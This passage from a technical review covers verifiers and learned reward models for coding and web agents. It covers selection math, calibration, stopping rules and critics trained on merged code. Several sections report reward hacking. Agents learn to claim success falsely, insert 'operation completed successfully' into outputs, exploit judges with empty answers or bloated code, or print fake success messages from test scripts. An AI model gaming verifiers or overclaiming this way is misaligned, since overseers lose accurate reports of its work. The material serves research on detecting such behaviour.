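|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym hybrid | Train the reader, not the test writer | Yes, for the reader |
| ExecCritic | Reward the test writer | No |
| Dockerless | Filter the training records | No |
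| Checklists by Sonnet | Scoring only | No |
| Programs in VerifierBench | Scoring only | On some tasks |
| Veritas | Scoring, and choosing edits to the scaffold | On tau2-bench |

Adding tests to a reader protects less against misleading claims than hiding the agent's words does. In the four-attempt example, suppose A ends by admitting that it could not run the full test suite, and its reading score drops from 0.7 to 0.05. The cut to the top three then removes A, the only correct attempt, before the test results are counted. D takes its place and wins with a score of 10.1.

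In some tasks, the agent has to tell the customer something, so its words are needed as evidence. *Veritas* doesn't let the conversation overrule the database on questions the database can settle. Zhang and colleagues added this rule after some programs accepted attempts whose dialogue contradicted the database. In one tau2-bench task, the ordinary scaffold's program accepted an attempt because a date of birth appeared in the conversation, although the database recorded no identity check. The Veritas program rejected it. The rule doesn't help with statements that aren't recorded in the database, such as a promise to call back.

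Independent evidence also doesn't remove the mistakes behind many false claims. If an agent misreads an issue and sincerely reports success, a test writer built on the same model may misread it the same way. Tao and colleagues say that separating their two agents keeps the patch from influencing the test but doesn't make the agents' errors independent. A test writer from another model family might share fewer of those errors. The better results with GPT-5.6-sol's tests are consistent with that, though GPT-5.6-sol may simply be a stronger model.

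None of these studies changed an agent's claims while keeping its work fixed, so none of them measures how much protection the extra evidence gives. Yin and colleagues come closest, with 798 attacks, some of which fabricate signs of success. Programs written by GPT-6-astra accepted 7.4% of the attacks and those written by GPT-5.6-sol accepted 0.8%. These rates also cover other kinds of attack, and a program could get a low rate by rejecting every solution, including correct ones.

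## Experiments that use verifier scores to select attempts and reward agents

Choosing attempts by verifier score favors those that the verifier mistakenly scores too high. Picking the best of several attempts does this once, while reinforcement learning does it repeatedly and can make these mistakes more common.

### Why Best@k levels off while Pass@k rises

Suppose an agent succeeds on one attempt in five, and a verifier approves 80% of successes and 10% of failures. Out of 100 attempts, it approves 16 of the 20 successes and 8 of the 80 failures. A user who picks at random from the 24 approved attempts gets a success two times in three. Drawing more attempts doesn't change this rate, because it adds successes and failures to the approved pool in the same proportion. If the verifier instead approves 20% of failures, the pool from 100 attempts contains 16 successes and 16 failures, and the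 rate falls to one in two.

In general, let $p$ be the agent's success rate, $t$ the share of successes that the verifier approves and $f$ the share of failures that it approves. The odds that an approved attempt is a success are

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{t}{f}$$

With only a few attempts, the verifier may reject them all, and the user then has to pick a rejected one. If $q$ is the share of attempts that the verifier rejects, this happens with probability $q^k$, so

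$$\text{Best@}k = (1-q^k)\,P(\text{success}\mid\text{approved}) + q^k\,P(\text{success}\mid\text{rejected})$$

The table applies this formula to the two verifiers.

| Attempts | Pass@k | Best@k, 10% of failures approved | Best@k, 20% of failures approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 31% | 30% |
| 4 | 59% | 46% | 41% |
| 8 | 83% | 60% | 48% |
| 16 | 97% | 66% | 50% |
| 32 | 99.9% | 67% | 50% |

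Pass@k keeps rising with k because it requires only one successful attempt. Best@k levels off at a ceiling set by the ratio $t/f$. For this agent, the ceiling would rise from 67% to 71% if the verifier approved every success instead of 80% of them, or from 67% to 80% if it approved 5% of failures instead of 10%.

Graded scores have a similar limit. As the pool grows, the selected attempt comes from a narrower range of top scores, and Best@k approaches the success rate of attempts in that range. If the range includes faulty attempts that the verifier scores too highly, Best@k can rise and then fall, as it did in Cobbe and colleagues' mathematics experiments.

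The ceiling also depends on how often the agent solves the task. With the better verifier, it is 89% on a task the agent solves half the time and 30% on one it solves 5% of the time, although pass@k approaches 100% on both.

The verifier's errors can also repeat within a task. If most failed attempts to fix the duration bug crash on "2h" and the verifier misses that fault, it approves failures about as often as successes, so more attempts bring almost no gain.

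### SWE-RM as a selector

Shum and colleagues used SWE-RM to choose among 32 attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task. This raised the success rate from 51.6% to 62.0% for Qwen3-Coder-Flash and from 67.0% to 74.6% for Qwen3-Coder-Max, gains of 52 and 38 tasks. They also ran four other methods on the same attempts. Agentless and one of the two DeepSWE verifiers rank patches by running tests that a model wrote, while the other two methods only read the attempts.

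| Selection method | Kind | OpenHands-LM-32B | Flash | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | Generated tests | 42.4% | 52.6% | 65.0% |
| DeepSWE | Generated tests | 44.2% | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| SWE-Gym verifier | Reads the trajectory | 41.6% | 51.2% | 65.4% |
| DeepSWE | Reads the trajectory | 44.6% | 53.2% | 66.2% |
| SWE-RM | Reads the trajectory | 48.8% | 62.0% | 74.6% |

On Max, three of the four other methods did worse than a single attempt. SWE-RM's training data came from Flash, Max and Claude Sonnet 4. It also led on OpenHands-LM-32B, which was not one of those sources, and this is some evidence that it transfers to other agents. The gains may be slightly overstated because the researchers chose their training recipe by comparing results on the same 500 tasks.

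SWE-RM multiplied the odds of success by about 1.5 for both Qwen agents. Its ratio $t/f$ in the formula must be higher than 1.5 on tasks where some attempts succeed and others fail, because no selector can change the result on a task that the agent always or never solves.

### Equal selection, opposite results in training

Shum and colleagues then tested whether a verifier that is good at selecting attempts also works as a reward. They used the early verifiers A and B, which had nearly equal selection gains (4.7 and 4.5 points). A was much better calibrated, and its AUC was 0.095 higher. The agent improved smoothly with A as the reward, but training with B became unstable and eventually collapsed.

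The researchers also plotted the scores of 32 attempts at each of eight tasks. A mostly gave successes high scores and failures low ones, while B's scores for the two groups overlapped.

Reinforcement learning uses all of a task's attempts, not only the top-scoring one as Best@k does. The training algorithm, GSPO, turns their rewards into advantages the same way GRPO does. The table shows the scores two invented verifiers give the same four attempts.

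| Attempt | Reliable verifier | Advantage | Unreliable verifier | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.9 | +1.26 | 0.9 | +1.26 |
| Success | 0.7 | +0.63 | 0.1 | −1.26 |
| Failure | 0.3 | −0.63 | 0.7 | +0.63 |
| Failure | 0.1 | −1.26 | 0.3 | −0.63 |

Both verifiers give the same attempt the highest score, so selection produces the same result with either one. Used as rewards, the unreliable verifier's scores discourage a successful attempt more strongly than any other in the group and encourage a failed one.

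Shum and colleagues similarly explain that the share of success-failure pairs a verifier misorders is 1 − AUC, and that each misordered pair pushes the agent in the wrong direction. But training compares attempts only with others at the same task, while the 0.095 gap is in AUC pooled across tasks. The overlapping scores suggest that B may well have been worse within tasks too, but the researchers do not report within-task AUC.

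They also argue, less convincingly, that a calibrated verifier produces, on average, the same update as the true labels. But a verifier that gives every attempt the agent's overall success rate is perfectly calibrated, and it makes every advantage zero, so the agent learns nothing.

Some calibration errors are also harmless. If a verifier adds 0.2 to every score or halves every score, the advantages stay the same. Calibration matters when the errors differ between attempts at the same task, or when a developer adds the score to another reward with a fixed scale.

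The experiment can't separate these causes. A and B also had different training data, and the researchers report no repeated runs. They measured calibration on a stored set of attempts, but *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) argues that a reward has to stay calibrated as the agent changes. A verifier that is well calibrated on stored attempts can still become miscalibrated during training.

### Combining the verifier with tests

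For their main training runs, Shum and colleagues added the verifier's score $s$, between 0 and 1, to a reward based on tests:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + s & \text{if the tests pass} \\ s & \text{if the agent finishes but the tests fail} \\ -0.5 + s & \text{if the agent doesn't finish} \end{cases}$$

A passing attempt gets between 1 and 2, and a finished attempt that fails gets between 0 and 1, so the verifier can't rank a failing attempt above a passing one. It can only grade attempts with the same test result, or rank a promising unfinished attempt above a poor finished one.

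This grading matters most when all the attempts at a task get the same test result. The agent would learn nothing from those attempts with tests alone, but the verifier's scores still differ between them.

A good verifier could also reduce the effect of test errors on the reward. Shum and colleagues describe a test reward based only on fail-to-pass tests. In the duration example, the patch that breaks "2h" passes both such tests, so it would earn the bonus of 1. If the verifier detected the crash and gave the patch a score of 0.1, the total reward would be 1.1, compared with 1.9 for a correct patch with a score of 0.9.

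The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had already learned from agent trajectories. They sampled 16 attempts at each task and removed tasks that were too easy or too hard. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent trained with both tests and SWE-RM solved 54.8% of tasks in a single attempt, compared with 51.8% for the agent trained with tests alone. The agent trained with SWE-RM alone improved faster at first but did less well later. The next table gives the results on other benchmarks.

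| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests alone | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Poorly calibrated verifier | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

The agent trained with the combined reward outperforms the one trained with tests alone on all five benchmarks, by 1.5 to 3 points. It solves 15 more tasks on SWE-bench Verified and, judging by the percentages, only two more on Terminal-Bench. All five results come from the same two agents, so one lucky training run could explain all of them.

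The large drop with the poorly calibrated verifier is much harder to attribute to chance. This verifier, which is separate from A and B, was trained on 5,000 trajectories, compared with roughly 100,000 for SWE-RM. Its trajectories came from one other agent and one task collection, and more of them were failures than successes. The result shows that a bad verifier can ruin training, but it doesn't show that poor calibration caused the drop.

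SWE-RM alone did about as well as tests on these four benchmarks, and *Dockerless* came similarly close to tests in a short run. A learned reward can therefore train a useful agent, at least for a while.

### How training can amplify claims

In reinforcement learning, the agent produces the attempts that it learns from, so if confident closing messages raise the score, they become more common.

The effect can be strong even when the verifier gives little weight to claims of success. Suppose four attempts at a hard task all fail. Two end with a claim of success and score 0.30, and the other two make no claim and score 0.25. The average is 0.275 and the standard deviation is 0.025, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Dividing by the standard deviation scales the 0.05 gap in scores up to the same advantages that two successes and two failures would get from the tests.

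The combined reward doesn't prevent this. When every attempt fails the tests, the verifier's score is the only thing that distinguishes the finished attempts.

A simple model shows how the effect builds up. Suppose a verifier scores correct work 0.90 if the agent claims success and 0.75 if it doesn't, and scores faulty work 0.75 with a claim and 0.50 without. At first, 20% of attempts are correct, and half of the correct attempts and half of the faulty ones end with a claim. Each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of attempt by its score, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. A developer would get this result by keeping each attempt with a probability equal to its score and training the agent to imitate the ones kept.

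| Rounds of training | Correct attempts | Failures that end with a claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50% |
| 1 | 25% | 60% |
| 5 | 44% | 88% |
| 10 | 64% | 98% |

The agent improves a lot, so the training looks successful. But almost all of its remaining failures now end with a claim of success.

On a task that the agent can't solve, the share of failures with a claim grows in the same way. The average score rises from 0.63 to 0.75 over ten rounds, although no attempt is correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses the more general case, in which average reward rises while performance on the intended task falls because the model more often makes errors that the verifier accepts.

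Comparing attempts within a group also limits the effect. If every attempt at a task already ends with an equally confident claim, the claim cancels out in the comparison and training does not amplify it. The agents most at risk are therefore those that sometimes admit failure, because training can teach them to stop admitting it.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested what determines which of a judge's weaknesses a model exploits first. The researchers trained a small model on mathematics problems, with language-model judges as the only source of reward. The weaknesses were kinds of empty answer that some judges accept, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". The model almost never wrote such answers on its own, so the researchers first fine-tuned it to produce 14 kinds at different rates.

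They predicted that the model would first exploit the kind of answer with the highest exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = \text{how often the model writes it} \times \text{how often the judge accepts it}$$

Twelve of the 36 main runs led to exploitation. The kind with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the kind that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where an accepted empty answer is often the only one in its group to earn a reward. The advantage of an accepted empty answer was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

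This result suggests that even a slight bias towards claims of completion deserves attention. Before fine-tuning, only 19 of the model's 174,760 answers were among the 14 kinds of empty answer. The coding agents in *Multi-step SWE* claimed completion without qualification in about half of the steps they failed. The comparison is loose because agents that claim completion have still done real work, unlike a model that gives an empty answer.

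### Measurements in trained models

No published study appears to have counted an agent's false claims before and after training against a verifier that learned from execution labels. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* suggests that agents may overclaim because training scores a report that admits partial coverage below one that claims full coverage. It also suggests that training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported, so false claims never came up during training. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

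The closest measurement comes from written answers to science questions. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models with a prompted judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. Before reinforcement learning, one model learned to imitate complete answers from a teacher that had the criteria and instructions to maximise the score. Another wrote its own answers and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word.

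After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of answers from the model that had imitated complete answers and 1.7% of the other model's. Most of the first model's flagged answers were flagged for mentioning the criteria or containing praise for the answer's correctness. The researchers had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with instructions not to give credit for claims alone. The first model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the other's fell from 0.894 to 0.889.

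One task required a derivation in statistical physics. The judge gave full marks to the first model, which described a derivation and stated that its answer met the criteria. The other model wrote out actual formulas and scored 0.648.

Both models had the same judge, so the difference came from how they began. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first model learned to claim compliance from some of the teacher's answers, and that reinforcement learning then amplified this tendency. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that a weakness matters more if the model already tends to produce the relevant text. It also suggests checking a coding agent's imitation trajectories before starting reinforcement learning.

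A model can also put claims of success where a reader expects evidence. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a model to predict what an environment would return after an agent's action, with most of the reward based on a judge's scores. The model learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully" into the predicted output. The researchers responded by basing a tenth of the reward on fixed rules, requiring exact matches for predictable content, and hiding the model's reasoning from the judge. They give no figures for how common the behaviour was. A coding agent could do something similar by writing test scripts that print messages claiming success, although the real environment would still control what the commands returned.

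Other models learned to exploit a judge without making claims. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent got a language-model judge to accept wrong answers by putting increasingly complex code into its tool calls. Adding a style check stopped this. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team used judges that scored web pages from their code and screenshots, and the model learned to write ever longer code. A judge that operated the page in a browser led to better test scores without the growth in length. Rewards based on tests also encourage shortcuts, so switching to execution doesn't remove the problem.

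A verifier that scores better on stored examples isn't necessarily safer as a reward. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) fine-tuned a small verifier for mathematics, raising its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. The improvement did not carry over to reinforcement learning, and the researchers detected reward hacking in some runs. Lyu and colleagues later compared the same verifier with the model it was built from. The fine-tuned version was more accurate on their own audit (0.979 against 0.933). But on hard problems, the model being trained exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the original in one of three.

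A more accurate judge helps when the difference in accuracy is large. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two judges, one that agreed with a reference panel 76% to 82% of the time and one that agreed 92% of the time. With the weaker judge, the reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and levelled off. The reward and the panel's score rose together with the stronger judge.

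*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compared 12 verifiers as rewards and concluded that training is robust to erroneous rewards, but it did not test specifically for reward hacking. With every verifier, the average length of answers to legal and financial questions grew from roughly 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, close to the limit.

*RLAnything* (2026) kept improving the reward model during training. Computer-use agents trained only on that model's scores for each step did better than agents trained on verifiable outcomes. A retrained verifier can learn from the agent's latest mistakes, including any new false claims, as long as reliable labels are available.

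### E-valuator: a stopping rule with a bounded error rate

Developers can also save computation by using scores to stop attempts that seem likely to fail, but a badly chosen threshold will stop many attempts that would have succeeded. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) uses labelled trajectories to limit how often this happens with any verifier, without retraining it.

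Using a verifier's scores to stop attempts can discard many successes even if the verifier is well calibrated. In an example from the paper, a calibrated verifier gives 99% of attempts a score of 0.005 and the other 1% a score of 0.5. Out of 100,000 attempts, 495 successes have the low score and 500 have the high one, so stopping every attempt that scores below 0.01 removes about half of all successes. Checking after every step adds another risk, because a single low score can stop an attempt that would have succeeded.

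E-valuator measures how much more typical the scores so far are of failures than of successes. If $S_1, \dots, S_t$ are the verifier's scores up to step $t$ and $\pi$ is the agent's success rate, the measure is

$$M_t = \frac{P(\text{failure} \mid S_1,\dots,S_t)}{P(\text{success} \mid S_1,\dots,S_t)} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The method has four steps:

1. Use half of the labelled trajectories to fit a simple statistical model at each step, which predicts success from the scores so far and gives an estimate of $M_t$.
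2. Take the successful trajectories in the other half and record the highest $M_t$ that each one reached.
3. Choose one of these maxima as the threshold, high enough that no more than a share $\alpha$ of future successes should cross it.
4. Stop a new attempt as soon as its $M_t$ goes above the threshold.

Using the maximum accounts for the repeated checks, however long an attempt lasts. The threshold could still be too low if the labelled successes are unusual, so the method allows a small probability $\delta$ of missing the target. The overall chance of stopping a success is then at most $\alpha + \delta$.

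To keep that chance below 10%, Sadhuka and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.09 and $\delta$ to 0.01. The second half of the data must then contain at least $\log 0.01 / \log 0.91$ successes, which rounds up to 49. With exactly 49, the rule stops an attempt only if it looks worse than any of those successes did at any point. An agent that succeeds one time in five would need about 490 labelled trajectories in total.

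The guarantee holds even if the verifier and the estimate of $M_t$ are inaccurate. If the verifier is poor, perhaps because confident claims mislead it, the rule still protects successes but catches few failures. The researchers note that swapping the roles of success and failure would instead bound the share of failures the rule misses.

The E-valuator experiments used six sets of mathematics and question-answering tasks, with three agents. The verifiers were fairly weak, with AUCs between 0.59 and 0.70. The table shows results for HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, with a 40% limit on the share of successful attempts that are stopped.

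| Stopping rule | Successes stopped | Failures stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Standard threshold for $M_t$, assuming exact estimates | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| E-valuator's threshold method on the raw score | 12% | 36% |

E-valuator stayed within the limit on all six datasets. Among the rules that did so, it stopped the most failures or tied for the most. Stopping attempts early saved tokens but also lowered accuracy. On the MATH benchmark, the agent used 84% of the original tokens, but its accuracy fell from 57% to 49%, so it produced only about 2% more correct answers per token. In the best case, it kept 90% of the original accuracy with 80% of the tokens, or about 12% more correct answers per token.

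The researchers did not test coding agents. For these agents, the guarantee would require accurate execution labels, the same verifier, a similar mix of tasks, and new successful attempts that resemble the labelled ones. The limit is an average over tasks, so the rule could let successful attempts on easy tasks continue while stopping most of the rare successes on hard ones. A verifier that mainly recognises difficult tasks would tend to cause this.

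Reinforcement learning would break the assumption by changing the agent. If training against the verifier changed how successful attempts looked, the old threshold could stop too many of them. The developer would then need newly labelled trajectories to set a new threshold.

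## Evidence from real use and from other kinds of agent

Almost every result so far compares a verifier's scores with test results on benchmark tasks. In ordinary use, a developer asks for a change, reads what the agent wrote, and keeps it, edits it or throws it away. A verifier trained on execution labels is useful there only if the work that passes tests is also the work developers keep.

The main evidence comes from an OpenHands study of 151,837 segments of real conversations with coding agents, which Wang and colleagues published in March 2026. They trained critics on different kinds of labels and tested them on real work and SWE-bench.

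### Labels from merged code

Real work has no test harness, so Wang and colleagues took labels from what later happened to the code. Their merge label records whether the project accepted the pull request. It exists for 9,750 segments (6%), and all segments that contributed to the same pull request share one label.

Code survival is a finer measure, available for 5,349 segments (4%). A program searches the output of the agent's commands for the identifiers of commits it created and matches them to the commits in the pull request. It then counts how much of that code is in the final version:

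$$\text{survival} = \frac{\text{the segment's lines that remain in the merged change}}{\text{all lines its commits added or modified}}$$

If it is unclear which segment produced a commit, the segment gets no survival label.

In the duration example, the agent's faulty patch adds two lines. If a reviewer notices that "2h" crashes, rewrites the second line and merges the result, the merge label is success, survival is 0.5 and the execution label is failure. If the reviewer misses the crash, survival rises to 1, although the agent's code is just as wrong.

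Wang and colleagues tried training the critic to predict three different measures of survival: whether all of a segment's lines survived, whether at least half did, and what fraction did.

### Ratings of the agent's behaviour

With so few outcome labels, most segments would be useless for training. The researchers therefore had OpenAI's o3 language model rate every segment on 24 points. Thirteen concern the agent's behavior, such as skipping tests or misunderstanding the request. Nine concern the user's next message, if there is one, and two concern infrastructure faults. The researchers did not tell o3 whether the code was merged or survived. They trained the critic, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, to predict these ratings as well as the outcome.

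The ratings also show how differently the same behaviour relates to test results and real outcomes. The table gives the percentage-point difference in success rate between segments with and without each problem.

| Problem | Real work | SWE-bench | SWE-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete implementation | +1 | −21 | −21 |
| Insufficient testing | −1 | −21 | −14 |
| Misunderstood intention | −5 | −25 | −16 |
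| Repeating a failed action | +6 | −20 | −19 |
| Adding unrequested features | +4 | −2 | −5 |
| User asks to undo the work | −13 | – | – |

An incomplete implementation nearly always affects test results, but it made no measurable difference in real work. One likely reason is that the user points out what is missing, the agent adds it in the next segment, and the lines from the first segment survive. The positive figures are harder to explain as effects of the behaviour itself. For instance, agents may get stuck in loops more often on large jobs, and those jobs may be more likely to be merged.

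### Critics on real outcomes

The next table compares critics by their AUC on real work and by how well they select among eight attempts at each of 148 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Each critic's AUC is measured on the kind of label it was trained on, except for the critic trained only on benchmark data.

| Training labels | AUC, merge | AUC, survival | Best@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym tests only | 0.48 | 0.45 | 45.6% |
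| Merge | 0.64 | – | 57.1% |
| Merge and ratings | 0.58 | – | 72.1% |
| Survival | – | 0.65 | 63.6% |
| Survival (all lines) and ratings | – | 0.69 | 73.8% |
| Survival (half the lines) and ratings | – | 0.54 | 72.1% |
| Survival (fraction) and ratings | – | 0.51 | 45.6% |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 0.50 | 57.9% |

The critic trained only on execution labels did no better than guessing on real work. Wang and colleagues conclude that training on real interactions is necessary, but this critic is a poor test of that idea. It was trained on only 4,238 trajectories, and Shum and colleagues found verifiers unreliable when trained on fewer than 5,000. It also chose worse than chance on SWE-bench, which uses the same kind of labels it was trained on. Because it couldn't recognise success on the benchmark, its results are weak evidence about whether that skill would carry over to real work.

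A better test would use a verifier that works on benchmarks, such as the one from Hu and Chong, but they leave other sources of data to future work.

The survival results are also less settled than the best AUC makes them look. Changing the cutoff from all lines to half lowered the AUC from 0.69 to 0.54. Wang and colleagues argue that survival is a better training label than merging because its AUC was 0.69, compared with 0.58 for merging. But without the behaviour ratings, the two critics scored 0.65 and 0.64, and they were predicting different labels.

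### Where the gain of 15.9 points comes from

On the 148 tasks with both successful and failed attempts, the only ones where selection can matter, the best critic raised the success rate from 57.9% to 73.8%, a gain of 15.9 points. Averaged over all 500 tasks, the gain is 4.7 points. Another comparison in the study, apparently on the full benchmark, shows a similar gain of 4.6 points, from 73.2% with random choice to 77.8% with the critic.

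Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each made four of the eight attempts at every task. The researchers also measured selection within each agent's four attempts. The table shows the gain over random choice, in percentage points.

| Training labels | Sonnet only | Opus only | Both agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym tests only | +3.9 | −8.8 | −12.3 |
| Survival | +7.0 | −8.1 | +5.7 |
| Survival (all lines) and ratings | +3.9 | +2.6 | +15.9 |
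| Survival (half the lines) and ratings | +1.8 | −1.2 | +14.2 |
| Survival (fraction) and ratings | +1.8 | +0.4 | −12.3 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that the critic in the third row improves selection for both agents, while the critic trained on survival alone does worse than chance on Opus. They infer that the ratings teach the critic to recognise failures that different models share. The gains behind this inference are small, at most six tasks for Sonnet and four for Opus.

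The last two rows suggest another explanation for the large gain. Neither critic is much better than the other at choosing among one agent's attempts, but when the agents' attempts are mixed, one critic gains 14.2 points and the other loses 12.3. This would happen if one critic tended to give higher scores to the stronger agent and the other to the weaker agent, regardless of each attempt's quality.

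A simple calculation supports this. Suppose the stronger agent succeeds in 71% of its attempts at these tasks and the weaker one in 45%. The study doesn't report these rates, but they average to the observed 58%. Now consider a rule that ignores the work and picks at random among the preferred agent's attempts whenever there are any.

| Selection method | Best@2 | Best@4 | Best@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
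| Always prefer the stronger agent | 65% | 71% | 71% |
| Survival (all lines) and ratings | 66.7% | 72.6% | 73.8% |
| Always prefer the weaker agent | 51% | 45% | 45% |
| SWE-Gym tests only | 49.2% | 44.2% | 45.6% |

The match is close at every number of attempts. The assumed rates would put the two agents about eight points apart on the full benchmark, an ordinary difference between two models. Much of the 15.9 points may therefore come from recognising the better agent, a shortcut that verifiers trained on mixed sources can learn. The same explanation makes the benchmark-trained critic look less bad, since most of its loss could come from scoring the weaker agent higher.

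The study also reports results for an early-stopping rule that accepts the first attempt scoring above 0.5. With the best critic, this rule gained 17.7 points and needed 1.35 attempts on average. But the benchmark-trained critic gained 12.9 points under the same rule, even though it chose worse than chance among eight attempts, so the gain is a doubtful measure of a critic's judgement.

### A conflicting result from another group

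In the *Dockerless* comparison, the OpenHands critic had an AUC of 48.6% on SWE-bench Verified. Wang and colleagues report AUCs between 59% and 66% for their critics on SWE-bench, with 62% for the best selector. The *Dockerless* test had 250 successes and 250 failures, so chance would typically shift the AUC by less than 3 points and can't easily explain the gap.

The critic's training labels can't explain the difference between the two figures either. If survival measures something other than correctness, or is a noisy measure of it, the critic should be weak on SWE-bench in general, which could explain why both figures are low. But both groups used test results as the reference, and presumably the same critic, so the difference has to come from the attempts or from how each group presented them.

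Wang and colleagues' attempts came from two Claude models in OpenHands, the scaffold the critic was trained on. The attempts in *Dockerless* came from several models, half in OpenHands and half in SWE-agent, which records tool calls differently. If the critic kept its AUC of 62 on the OpenHands half and performed at chance on the SWE-agent half, its overall AUC would be between about 53 and 56, depending on how the scores from the two halves overlapped. This assumes that successes and failures were balanced in both halves. An unfamiliar format could therefore explain about half of the gap or more, but probably not all of it.

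The choice of attempts may explain some of the remainder. About 69% of the attempts behind Wang and colleagues' AUC were successes, compared with 58% on the 148 mixed tasks, so the AUC seems to include tasks that the agents always or never solved. A critic can raise that AUC by recognising easy tasks. The *Dockerless* set has equal numbers of successes and failures, and the way it was balanced could have removed some of that advantage.

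Scoring the *Dockerless* attempts separately for each scaffold would resolve much of this uncertainty. Until then, the most cautious reading is that the critic has a weak ability to judge attempts in its own scaffold and no demonstrated ability to judge attempts in others.

### Narrow tests and noisy outcomes

Code can pass its tests and still be hard to review, solve a slightly different problem from the user's, or add features nobody wanted. Tests can also be too strict. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an audit of the checking programs in OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks. The auditors found no failed attempts marked as successes, but two annotators found 37 and 35 successful attempts marked as failures, and agreed on 34 of them. One agent saved a picture as "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the program accepted only names such as "Huashan Mountain.jpg". Another did the job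 with shell commands when the program expected clicks.

Merge and survival labels avoid these mistakes because a person decides what to keep. But maintainers may reject good code because the project's plans have changed, or accept bad code because nobody tested it carefully. Merging also gives a useless segment the same label as the one that solved the problem. Survival labels measure how much of the text remains, so renaming a variable can make correct work look deleted, while a harmless but pointless function survives in full. Segments with survival labels also aren't a random sample, because only segments with an identifiable commit can get one.

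Label noise alone doesn't explain the benchmark-trained critic's AUC of 0.45. Random label errors shrink the gap between every critic's AUC and 0.5 by the same factor. The best survival critic reached 0.69, and no critic can exceed 1 on perfect labels, so at least 0.19/0.50, or 38%, of the gap should remain. A critic with a true AUC of 0.70 would then score at least 0.58. Either the benchmark-trained critic was bad, or survival depends on things that tests do not measure. The calculation assumes random errors, but the survival critic may have learned quirks of the label, such as which kinds of project rarely revise an agent's code.

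Some evidence suggests that code survival and test success overlap. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a coding agent on 3,673 segments whose code had survived completely, and it solved 50.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. Training on the same number of random segments gave 46.2%, and training on the segments the critic scored highest gave 47.8%. Compared with random selection, selecting segments by observed survival led to 21 more solved tasks, and selecting them by the critic's predictions led to eight more. Part of the benefit may come from requiring a commit, which excludes segments where the agent only answered a question or never finished.

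For now, execution labels are better than survival for judging whether code works, but survival is better for judging whether anyone wanted it. A developer could train a critic to predict the two separately, so that no one mistakes a low survival score for a prediction that the code will crash.

### Web and computer-use agents

A computer-use agent operates software by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. A web agent does this in a browser. Programs exist to check some of their tasks, but many others have no fixed answer that a program could look for. *Weblica* (2026) therefore trains web agents with a prompted GPT-4o judge, which agrees with people 88% of the time.

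Rosset, Sharma and colleagues describe one of the most elaborate prompted judges, the Universal Verifier, in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026). It works in five steps:

1. It writes a list of criteria from the task alone, before reading the attempt, so the agent's behaviour can't influence them.
2. It rates every screenshot for relevance to every criterion and keeps the most relevant ones for each.
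3. It scores the criteria from the record of actions, then again with the screenshots, which overrule the agent's claims.
4. It looks for side effects that the user did not request, such as an extra item in a shopping cart.
5. It gives a score for how well the agent worked and a separate yes or no on whether the user got the result.

The last step matters because websites often block agents. If an agent finds the right product but a login page then blocks it, an execution label would record only the failure, even though the agent can have worked well.

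Rosset and colleagues compared the verifier's judgments with human labels on two sets of attempts. The false positive rate is the share of failed attempts that a verifier accepts. WebVoyager and WebJudge are earlier prompted judges.

| Verifier | Kappa, internal set | False positives | Kappa, external set | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, original model | 0.31 | 45% | 0.13 | 60% |
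| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 0.36 | 28% |
| WebJudge, original model | 0.44 | 22% | 0.26 | 40% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 0.31 | 26% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 0.58 | 8% |

The external set of 106 attempts is the fairer test because the researchers tuned the design on the internal one. On the external set, the verifier agreed with the two human labellers about as well as they agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.53 to 0.57). Upgrading only the underlying model of the older judges removed many of their false positives, but on the internal set it also made them reject far more good work.

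The published rates imply that about 18 of the 106 external attempts succeeded. The verifier accepted about 12 of the successes and about 7 of the 88 failures, so more than a third of the attempts it accepted were failures. It also rejected nearly a third of the successes.

When the annotators could read the verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. They may have noticed errors they had missed, or they may have deferred to a confident explanation. Human labels are therefore not a perfect reference either.

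### When the evidence is screenshots

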